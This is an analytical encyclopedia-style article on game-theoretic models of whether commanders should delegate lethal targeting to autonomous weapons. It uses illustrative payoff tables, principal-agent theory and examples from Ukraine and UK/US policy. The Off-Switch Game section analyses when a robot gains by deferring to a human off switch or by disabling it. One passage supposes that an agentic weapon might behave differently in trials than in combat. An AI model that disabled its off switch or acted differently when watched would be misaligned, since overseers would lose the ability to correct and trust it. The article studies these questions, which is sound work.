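# Game-theoretic models of delegating lethal decisions to autonomous weapons

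## Autonomous weapons, the people around them and the language of games

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Engineers design it, officials approve it and a soldier switches it on, but no person chooses the specific target at the moment of attack. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game-theoretic models of autonomous weapons, a government or commander has reasons for delegating a lethal decision and faces an enemy who also acts for reasons. Researchers use these models to find which choices each side would keep after adjusting to the other.

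### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. One definition now used in general debate comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a reissue of a 2012 policy. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system falls between the two, because it picks its own targets but lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

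Academic writers more often speak of a loop. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack, on the loop when a person can stop an attack, and out of the loop when a person does neither. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, says that "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" the operator-supervised one. But the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human on the loop, which the Pentagon classes as autonomous. The Pentagon's usage suits a strategic analysis better because it depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is silent, or the radio link is cut, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but a supervised weapon will go ahead.

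The boundary is still blurred in places. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside an area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets, and no person can watch and react at anything like its speed. The commander who turned it on can also turn it off, which might seem to put a human on the loop, and the entry adds that the difference is one of degree. The meaning of "specific target group" also blurs the boundary. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a particular model of tank, so a drone ordered to attack one column is semi-autonomous, while a drone ordered to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

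Users can also move the same weapon between categories. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator "on the loop" watches. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition long before anyone debated it. Autonomy in this sense is partly a decision by whoever fields the weapon, and game theory can study that decision.

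The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. That phrase never appears in the directive, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed of the 2012 version. Horowitz (2025), who directed the Pentagon office in charge of the policy when officials were preparing the 2023 update, was still correcting the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive does require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against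 incoming missiles and other objects are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change seems to matter little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

That text may not last. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June according to the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have made a replacement public since. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer in a speech on 30 September, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’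 to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is so far a plan, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives 1 October 2027 as the deadline for a pathway towards it.

### One strike, from the government to the machine

Just Security describes a strike that shows how a lethal decision passes down a chain. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. The question is whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

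The government made its part of the decision much earlier, when it approved the drone. Its officials had trial results and a legal review, and they could refuse the weapon, restrict its use or demand changes, but they knew nothing about this valley or these tanks. They want a working weapon at a tolerable risk. The U.S. Department of Defense says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Officials may learn little about a weapon once it is in service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor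 their project after deployment, and six had identified risks in using theirs in the field. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons.

The brigade commander has information about the battle that no official in the capital has, but it is already twenty minutes old when the swarm takes off. The commander can choose the target group, limit the search area and time, and decide whether the drones need approval before they attack. The commander cares about destroying tanks, but also about the lives of the brigade's own soldiers and a possible inquiry if the swarm hits a school bus.

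Further down the chain of command, the operator launches the swarm and can watch its camera feeds as long as the radio link holds. Depending on the weapon, the operator can approve an attack, stop one, or only watch. Operators share most of the commander's aims, but they also want to get through the shift, to stay alive if the control post is near the front, and to avoid being responsible for a mistake.

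The machine has more current information than any of the people involved, because it has a live image of whatever is under the trees. It has no orders beyond its settings and no information about why this formation mattered. It can search, track and attack within the limits people programmed. Modellers disagree about whether to describe it as wanting anything, but it has at least a rule that scores an image and triggers an attack based on the score.

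Most of the authority is thus at the top of the chain, while most of the current information is at the bottom. Each level must either wait for information to go up and permission to come down, or let the level below decide. Just Security points out that in the case of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether approval to attack the original formation still covers a lone tank in a barn, and whether the commander is accountable for an unlawful attack on it.

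### The strike as a game

A game-theoretic model of the strike starts with the players, the parties whose choices the model is meant to explain. Two of them are the brigade commander and the enemy officer who runs the radio jammers. Each has two actions. The commander either requires an operator's approval for each attack, which needs a radio link, or lets the swarm choose. The enemy officer either jams or leaves the jammers off. Information is what each player knows when choosing, and in this version neither knows the other's choice before making their own. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards.

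The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The commander gets 4 for hitting the tanks with a human check, 3 for hitting them without one (because some unchecked attacks will go wrong), and 0 if the swarm comes home unused. The enemy loses 4 if the tanks are hit and gains 1 from jamming whether or not they are hit, since jamming also blinds other drones. Each cell lists the commander's payoff first.

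| | Enemy does not jam | Enemy jams |
|---|---|---|
| Commander requires approval | 4, −4 | 0, 1 |
| Commander lets the swarm choose | 3, −4 | 3, −3 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The commander likes the top left cell best, but it is not an equilibrium, because jamming raises the enemy's payoff from −4 to 1. The top right cell is not one either, because when the link is jammed the commander gets 3 by letting the swarm choose and 0 by keeping the human check. At the bottom left, the enemy would again switch to jamming. Only the bottom right cell is an equilibrium. There the commander gives up the human check, although they would prefer to keep it if the enemy did not jam.

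A small change in the payoffs can undo this result. If the enemy loses 1 by jamming instead of gaining 1, its payoffs in the right-hand column become −1 and −5, and no cell is stable. The enemy does better by jamming only when the commander requires approval, and the commander does better by requiring approval only when the enemy does not jam. Each side could therefore exploit an opponent that always did the same thing, so the equilibrium is a pair of probabilities: the commander requires approval in a quarter of strikes and the enemy jams in a quarter of them. At those rates the commander expects 3 from either action (approval yields 4 in three-quarters of strikes) and the enemy expects −4 from either, so neither has a reason to change.

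Calling an outcome an equilibrium means that it is stable and does not imply approval. The table includes no payoffs for the people who live in the valley, so their deaths affect the analysis only as far as the commander or the enemy cares about them.

Three further terms describe what happens inside one army. A principal assigns a task to an agent, who has different information or aims. The government is the commander's principal, and the commander is the operator's. Moral hazard means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the consequences. For example, an operator who expects an inquiry to blame the software has less reason to study the screen. Commitment means giving up a later choice in order to change what others do. A drone that cannot receive a recall signal can serve as a commitment only if the enemy knows it cannot be recalled. Otherwise, the commander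 has lost control of the drone without changing anyone's behaviour.

### The machine as a player or as a tool

The literature is divided on whether to model the operator and the machine as principal and agent too. In some models, the machine is a tool that carries out a rule its owner chose earlier. Its errors are treated as random, and only people have incentives. In other models, the machine is a player with its own objective, and the analyst asks what it will do given that objective and everyone else's behaviour.

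The tool model and the player model can both describe the same drone. Let *p* be the probability, given the camera image, that an object is one of the tanks. Let *B* be the commander's gain from hitting a tank and *L* the loss from hitting anything else. An attack is worth making when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). A commander who thinks a wrong hit is four times as bad as a right hit is good wants the drone to hold fire below 0.8. Suppose, for illustration, that the developers gave hits and errors equal weight in training, so the drone fires from 0.5 upwards. It attacks when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8, where the commander would not. In the tool model, somebody set the threshold wrongly and testing should find the fault. In the player model, the drone has its own payoffs, in which *L* equals *B*, and the commander has the usual problem of a principal whose agent has different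 payoffs.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour when circumstances change. A weapon modelled as a tool follows a fixed rule, so an enemy who learns the rule can work around it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition of Russian drones. A weapon modelled as a player would look for its best response to the sheeting. It might also behave differently in trials than in combat if that served its objective. A tool model can produce such behaviour only if the modeller writes it into the rule.

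*Warfare* classes every existing weapon as a tool and would count a machine as an actor only if it had something like moral agency, which no machine has. That is a test for responsibility, and a weaker test is enough for predicting behavior. A system can be a useful player in a model if its choices fit some objective better than they fit any short list of instructions, whether or not anyone could blame it. For a drone that carries a list of object classes to attack, the tool model is simpler and loses little accuracy. The tool model is less suited to the systems that the company Scale AI calls "agentic", which would "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps, according to the description quoted by Just Security. The owner of such a system may not know in advance which rule it will end up following.

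### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

Reports from Ukraine describe killings in which no person chose the final target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that quadcopters without any operator control killed Russian soldiers in a trial about two years earlier. Retellings of the interview differ. The Bulgarian article *Украински AI* describes a one-off test of ten drones near Bakhmut that killed two soldiers, while *Savaş tarihinde ilk* (2026), from the Turkish outlet Takvim, describes one drone that waited about ten minutes and then struck several soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy builds such weapons and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against using them this way, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, also told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed in autonomous mode as early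 as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. The same New York Times investigation documents a Russian strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, the date given in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Ukrainian investigators found no control antennas on the wreckage and recovered unencrypted code that listed the classes of object to attack. The software was apparently aiming for propane tanks at a petrol station, but the drone hit an apartment building on the way, so the deaths resulted from a flight failure rather than a wrong choice of target. Headlines such as Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* may slightly overstate the drone's autonomy. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to a specific station, in which case the Pentagon might well call it semi-autonomous,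 whereas International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that they sent it only to the general vicinity.

Jamming gives armies a clear reason to let weapons choose their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine that are increasingly able to pick targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot. Ukrainian intelligence sees the camera navigation of Russia's V2U drone as a response to GPS disruption, International Business Times reports, though this explains autonomous navigation better than autonomous targeting. In Britain the argument has been about rivals. British policy since 2022 has required human involvement appropriate to the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and the Ministry of Defence began to review its rules in February 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's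 *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries will not observe the same limits. He denied any conflict with official policy, according to in.gr's account of the interview, *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). A new government has since doubled down on military AI, as Cole and Wilkinson (2026) put it in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) objects on behalf of a campaign group that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. By December another minister, Luke Pollard, was assuring Parliament that humans must stay involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets, according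 to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, which summarises his answer from the UK Defence Journal. Both ministers' statements can fit the policy, because "appropriate to the context" sets no minimum level of human involvement.

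## When a commander gains by removing human approval

If a rule requires human involvement to be "appropriate to the context", somebody has to judge when an operator's approval is worth waiting for. Operators stop some strikes that would have gone wrong, but waiting for their approval delays or prevents other strikes, because targets move, radio links fail and an operator can study only one image at a time. A commander gains by removing approval when the loss from delayed and missed strikes exceeds the benefit of stopping the bad ones. A small model shows what the loss and the benefit depend on.

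### Models of the commander, the operator and the weapon

No published model appears to solve the full problem of a commander who decides whether to require approval, an operator who gives or refuses it, a weapon that makes mistakes and an enemy who reacts. The nearest one covers the operator and the weapon. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a weapon that scans an area containing targets and objects that resemble them. The machine and the operator each measure a different property of an object, such as its appearance or its electromagnetic signature. Neither measurement is conclusive, because readings from targets and from other objects form two overlapping bell curves. The farther apart the curves are, the easier it is to tell targets from other objects. The machine labels the object, and the operator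 combines that label with their own reading, then engages or aborts, whichever has the higher expected payoff.

Douer and Meyer use this set-up to calculate how much of the decision is the operator's. If *Y* is the machine's label, *X* the operator's action and *H* the entropy (a measure of uncertainty), the operator's share is *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*), the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the label is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, and 1 if the label doesn't help predict the action. For a rational operator with the same payoffs as the machine's designers, the share depends mainly on how well the machine recognises targets compared with the operator. It falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good, and almost to 0 when it is more than three times as good. If they are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% when both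 are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine's label adds little to the operator's own reading. Disagreement about payoffs raises the share. With a machine three times as good as the operator, it rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two used very different thresholds for attacking.

These results are the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, because Douer and Meyer assume an operator who always responds and a target that waits. Their model leaves out time, so the equivalence may not hold for a jammed swarm, where the two designs behave very differently. A large share of influence also doesn't mean that the operator improves the strikes. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1 and would make the strikes worse. Douer and Meyer exclude that case by assuming a rational operator, but a commander with real operators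 has to know how much their influence improves or worsens the strikes.

*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, sketches a framework with commanders, soldiers, machines and enemies who try to deceive. Each party estimates what the others want and know, builds a game from those estimates and picks its best course of action. If a machine is unsure of its commander's intent, its best action may be to ask. The article is conceptual and does not solve such a game for a strike. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses people who delegate to machines that then interact with one another. It separates alignment (whether the machine has its principal's preferences) from capability (how well it can satisfy them). A badly set threshold in a drone would be a failure of alignment, and a poor camera would be a failure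 of capability.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, gives the clearest account of what a human veto is worth. It considers a robot that works for a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The table gives the payoff to the person, which the robot also tries to maximise.

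| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person allows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person knows *U* and chooses well. They allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, written max(*U*, 0). That is never less than *U*, the payoff from acting at once, and never less than 0, the payoff from switching off. Because this holds for every possible value of *U*, it also holds on average, and the robot cannot lose by deferring. Its gain over the better of the other two moves is

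E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over the values the robot thinks *U* might have.

If the robot would otherwise act, the gain from deferring to a person who judges perfectly equals the probability that the plan is harmful multiplied by the average harm in those cases. If the robot would otherwise switch itself off, the gain comes from good plans that the person allows to go ahead. A robot that is almost sure its plan is good expects the person to stop it very rarely, so the gain is close to 0. If the robot is completely sure, deferring gains nothing, and any chance of human error makes it a loss.

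Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the person err, more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the plan, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ|Pr(*C*) is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning, rather than a person, triggered the switch. The term σ²E[π′] is the benefit of the person's judgement, which shrinks when the robot is more certain (smaller σ²) or the person's choices follow *U* less closely (smaller π′). In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot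 judge its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot that first learns about the person's preferences from signals never has a reason to disable the switch if the person is fully rational, but with a less rational person will keep the switch only if the robot is uncertain.

Bell-curve beliefs about *U* and smooth error rates are a poor fit for a strike. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about *U* and lets the person wrongly veto good plans at one rate and wrongly approve bad plans at another. The value of deferring, compared with acting at once, is then the harm avoided when the person stops bad plans minus the benefit lost when the person vetoes good ones.

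### What approval of a strike is worth

A strike differs from the game in that the commander, not the drone, decides in advance whether the drone must ask for approval, and the uncertainty is mainly about the facts on the ground, such as what is under the trees, rather than about what the commander wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences could still choose disastrously if it lacked a fact the person had. An operator's approval therefore has value only if the operator knows or notices something that the drone does not. Douer and Meyer reach the same condition from their own model.

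Let *U* be the value of attacking an object and 0 the value of holding fire. All numbers in this example and its variations are invented for illustration. Out of every 100 objects the drone wants to attack, 90 are military targets, each worth +10, and 10 are civilian vehicles, each worth −60. Attacking all of them yields an average of 9 − 6 = 3 per object. An operator who never errs stops the ten civilian strikes and raises the average to 9, so perfect approval is worth 6 per object.

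A fallible operator vetoes 10% of the good strikes and approves 50% of the bad ones. The good strikes contribute 8.1 and the bad ones subtract 3, for a payoff of 5.1, which is 2.1 higher than without approval. A rubber-stamping operator vetoes only 2% of the good strikes but approves 90% of the bad ones. The payoff is then 8.82 − 5.4 = 3.42, and approval adds 0.42. Suppose that waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 1 for each object.

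| Who decides | Average payoff before delay | Value of approval | Payoff after delay | Civilian strikes per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | 3 | none | 3 | 10 |
| Perfect operator | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Fallible operator | 5.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Rubber-stamping operator | 3.42 | 0.42 | 2.42 | 9 |

The commander gains from removing human approval only when the operator rubber-stamps. Removing that operator adds one civilian strike for every 100 objects, a small increase because the operator was stopping so few. The commander would gain more by turning the rubber-stamping operator into a fallible one, if training or a better screen could do it. The comparison between approval and no approval leaves that option out.

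The drone's accuracy matters as much as the operator's. A drone attacking without approval does better than holding fire only if more than six in seven (about 86%) of the objects it chooses are military. A perfect operator's approval is worth most, about 8.6, at exactly that percentage, because the commander is then least sure whether to attack. At 99% it is worth only 0.6, which is less than the loss from delay, so the commander would remove even a perfect operator. The fallible operator's approval is worth the delay when between about 80% and 94% of the objects are military, while the rubber-stamping operator's approval isn't worth it at any percentage.

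Writers disagree about how far weapons will move along this scale. Douer and Meyer expect that future weapons will "almost certainly outperform humans" at tasks such as telling combatants from non-combatants. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an article from the US National Defense University, argues that only human reasoning can assess proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain) and collateral risk. They could both be right, since recognising a tank is a different task from judging whether destroying it is worth the damage to the barn around it. If so, a more accurate camera would remove the need for a human to confirm the target, but a human would still have to judge whether the strike is proportionate.

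A commander needs much less confidence in a weapon to remove human approval for one class of strike than to trust it in general. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies a principal and an agent with the same payoffs but different beliefs. It proves that the principal will prefer to delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she comes to expect this too. Few commanders could trust a drone that much. But to remove approval only for strikes on tanks in open country, a commander just needs to expect better results there from delegating to the drone than from requiring approval.

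### Speed, jamming and the number of targets

The simplest source of delay cost is speed. If a target is likely to be gone in a few seconds, the delay cost might be 3 instead of 1, and the commander would remove the fallible operator too. Above 6, no operator is worth the wait. A ship under missile attack is roughly in this situation. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of recommendations to the US Congress, proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI argues that with less time an operator can end up approving attacks without scrutiny, and INSS likewise accepts some delay because it can allow a more accurate judgement.

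On this view, delay makes the operator more accurate. Suppose an operator who answers instantly is a rubber stamp, worth 0.42 to the commander, while one who takes five seconds is fallible but worth 2.1. If the delay reduces the commander's payoff by 1, waiting yields 1.1 and hurrying yields 0.42, so the legal minimum would require only what the commander should want anyway. If the delay reduces the payoff by 2, waiting yields 0.1 and the commander would use the waiver. The rule would therefore have most effect on commanders who misjudge the trade-off or who bear only part of the harm.

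Waiting can also benefit a commander, because *U* can rise as well as fall while an operator thinks. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an operator and an AI system jointly assessing whether a strike is proportionate in an area full of civilians. The balance of military advantage over civilian harm is positive for only 44% of the mission, and for the rest the strike has to be delayed, replanned or abandoned. The percentage depends on parameters chosen for the demonstration, but the general point about waiting doesn't.

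Jamming delays approval indefinitely. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that constant supervision gives an enemy more ways to attack a weapon, including electronic warfare, because the operator must always be able to observe and intervene. Approval by the fallible operator yields 5.1 when the link works, against 3 for the drone alone. If delay does no other harm and a drone that needs approval comes home unused when the link is cut, approval is the better rule until the enemy jams about 41% of strikes. The limit is about 12% for the rubber-stamping operator and about 67% for the perfect one.

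A commander can also order the drone to request approval when it has a link and decide on its own when it does not. With the fallible operator, this rule yields 5.1 on clear days and 3 on jammed ones, so it beats both fixed rules whenever some days are jammed and others are clear. However, it lets the enemy control when the human is removed, since the enemy can jam the link.

If an operator needs ten seconds per image and a swarm finds thirty objects a minute, the operator can check only six of them, and checking one leaves less time for the others. The commander should therefore send the operator the doubtful cases. When the drone is 99% confident that a target is military, requiring the fallible operator's approval is worth about −0.7, because wrong vetoes lose more than the operator gains by preventing the few bad strikes. At 86% confidence, it is worth about 3.4. Sorting cases this way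 requires the drone to report its confidence accurately.

Speed, jamming and large numbers all make human approval more burdensome without making the machine any better. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the same concern about AI agents in cyber operations. Organisations may delegate to agents for speed, or because there are too many to manage one by one. Agents given authority for reasons other than reliability may make more mistakes. In the strike example, raising the delay cost from 1 to 3 leads the commander to remove the fallible operator, which doubles civilian strikes from 5 to 10 per 100 objects even though the software is unchanged.

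Commanders can also exercise judgement earlier, as armies already do in air defence. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, cites weapons control statuses. These are three standing orders (hold, tight and free) that tell a unit how freely it may fire, so nobody has to approve each shot. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, and Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, wants rules for their use built on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Suppose a commander keeps the drone away from roads, so that it misses a fifth of the military targets but avoids nine of the ten civilian vehicles. The drone then attacks 72 military targets and one civilian vehicle without asking anyone. The payoff is 6.6 for each of the original 100 objects, compared with 4.1 for the fallible operator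 once delay is included. Results like this support the American research organisation CNA (2018), which questions whether human control over the trigger pull cures the risks of autonomy. But restrictions depend on what the commander knew beforehand, and in the earlier example the commander's information was twenty minutes old when the swarm took off.

### Where the assumptions can fail

These calculations all assume that the commander knows the probabilities. In practice the 90% would come from trials, and the valley may differ from the test range. If the true figure is 80%, the drone alone loses 4 per object instead of gaining 3. Requiring the fallible operator's approval still gains 0.2 per object, after subtracting the loss from delay. Approval therefore partly protects against a wrong estimate, and the model understates the value of approval to a commander who doubts the trials. The operator's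 error rates are uncertain too. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator knows exactly how accurate the machine is, which they call a best-case scenario.

The example also measures dead civilians, destroyed tanks and lost time in the same units. If a civilian strike counts as −20 and not −60, the drone alone yields 7 and the fallible operator is worth only 0.1, so the commander removes approval. The fallible operator's approval is worth the delay only when a civilian strike counts as between −38 and −142. Beyond −142, the commander does best to hold fire unless a better operator is available. In Douer and Meyer's main numerical example, the stakes in judging a non-target correctly are two-thirds of those for a target, while in the invented strike here they are six times as large. Douer and Meyer's general findings hold when this ratio changes, as long as designers and operators agree on it,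 but the decision to keep or remove an operator depends on the ratio. When delay puts the commander's own soldiers at risk, the penalty for delay depends on how much their lives count relative to those of civilians, which game theory cannot determine.

Commanders may not have a stable scale of this kind. *Regulating Autonomous Agents Facing Conflicting Objectives*, a study of how British commanders use the authority delegated to them, cites experiments in which experienced officers usually behaved as if they were maximising expected payoff. But their apparent rationality often disappeared when the immediate mission conflicted with the aims of the wider campaign, as it would if destroying a tank turned a village against the army.

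Models that treat strikes as independent miss another reason to keep a human. Drones in a swarm run the same software, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the software is right about this valley and all 100 objects are tanks, and a 10% chance that it is wrong and all 100 are tractors. Without human intervention, the average payoff is still 3 per object. But an operator who cannot judge a single image can raise it to 8.94, almost as much as perfect approval would, by recalling the swarm after seeing the first burning tractor. If errors were independent, that tractor would give no reason to recall the other drones. Recall also works only if the drones attack one after another and the communication link holds.

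*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a non-military project in which incidents cluster over time and control passes between an AI system and a human who is costly to employ. A policy trained in simulation becomes quicker to hand control to the human after incidents and quicker to hand it back after a quiet period. When the AI started in control, the policy scored about 4.5 points better than leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the human started in control, it scored about 1.4 points better than leaving the human in charge. How losses are distributed also matters. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* argues that in military supply, a ship that either arrives or sinks calls for a different degree of delegation than a land route that loses a little every day. A commander who fears one catastrophe more than many small errors would give up more to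 keep a human who can halt the swarm than the average payoff suggests.

The example treats the share of civilian vehicles as fixed, but the enemy can change it. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which means mistaking an opponent's deliberate actions for the randomness of nature. An enemy who learns what the drone's camera responds to can disguise tanks and make tractors look like them. If that lowers the military share from 90% to 80%, the drone alone goes from gaining 3 per object to losing 4. The operator helps only if the disguise doesn't fool them too, which is doubtful when they are looking at the same video as the drone. Deception is most dangerous under the compromise that lets the drone choose for itself whenever it loses the link, because the enemy can jam the link to remove the operator and then show the drone false targets. A commander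 who expects this would do better with a drone that holds fire when the link fails, although jamming alone could then stop the attack.

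## How carefully an operator checks the machine

The same operator can be fallible at the start of a shift and a rubber stamp by the end of it, although the strike example treated the perfect operator, the fallible one and the rubber stamp as three different people. Checking a target takes effort, and the commander sees only the approval, not how closely the operator looked. The commander is therefore a principal whose agent can skip the work without anyone noticing, at least until a strike goes wrong.

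### The checking game

Suppose a drone proposes a strike, and the operator can approve it at once or check it first. Let *e* be the probability that the proposal is wrong, *c* the probability that a check reveals the mistake, *L* the operator's own loss from approving a wrong strike and *k* the effort of checking. A check saves the operator *ecL* on average, so it pays when

*ecL* > *k*.

The loss *L* covers whatever the operator personally suffers, such as guilt, an inquiry or a stalled career.

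The numbers for this game are again invented for illustration. Suppose a check catches 80% of mistakes, and the operator loses 100 from a wrong strike and 2 from the effort of checking. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than 2/(0.8 × 100) = 2.5% of the machine's proposals are wrong. The table assumes that a check never stops a good strike.

| Machine's error rate | Does the operator check? | Wrong strikes per 100 proposals |
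|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2.0 |
| 2.6% | Yes | 0.52 |
| 2.4% | No | 2.4 |
| 1% | No | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.5 |

Making the machine more accurate can lead to more wrong strikes if the operator stops checking its proposals. When the machine errs in 10% of its proposals, the operator checks them all and stops eight of every ten wrong strikes, so two per 100 proposals go ahead. If engineers cut the error rate to 2.4%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the operator approves everything and 2.4 wrong strikes per 100 proposals go ahead.

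A large enough further improvement reverses this. Once the error rate is below 2%, the unchecked machine causes fewer wrong strikes than the original machine did with checking, and at 1% it causes half as many. To do better than a machine that errs in 2.6% of its proposals, which the operator still checks, the unchecked machine needs an error rate below 0.52%, a fifth of 2.6%, because checking stops four out of five mistakes.

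The commander may want much more checking than the operator does. If a wrong strike counts as a loss of 1,000 to the commander and the effort of checking still counts as 2, checking is worthwhile to the commander down to an error rate of 0.25%. Between 0.25% and 2.5%, there is moral hazard because the commander wants checks that the operator doesn't find worth the effort. Requiring approval in this range delays strikes, but the operator approves them without checking. Below 0.25%, both agree that checking isn't worth the effort.

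Fatigue and workload raise the threshold. If a check takes an effort of 6 at the end of a long shift, the operator stops checking any machine with an error rate below 7.5%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the targeting software Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The software does much of the sorting, but each remaining person is probably responsible for far more targets.

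The operator also relies on an estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. If the trials showed 1% but the true rate in this valley is 10%, the operator approves everything, ten wrong strikes per 100 go ahead, and without checking the operator has little chance of noticing the difference. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The machine's error started the chain of events, but established practice favoured the automated settings.

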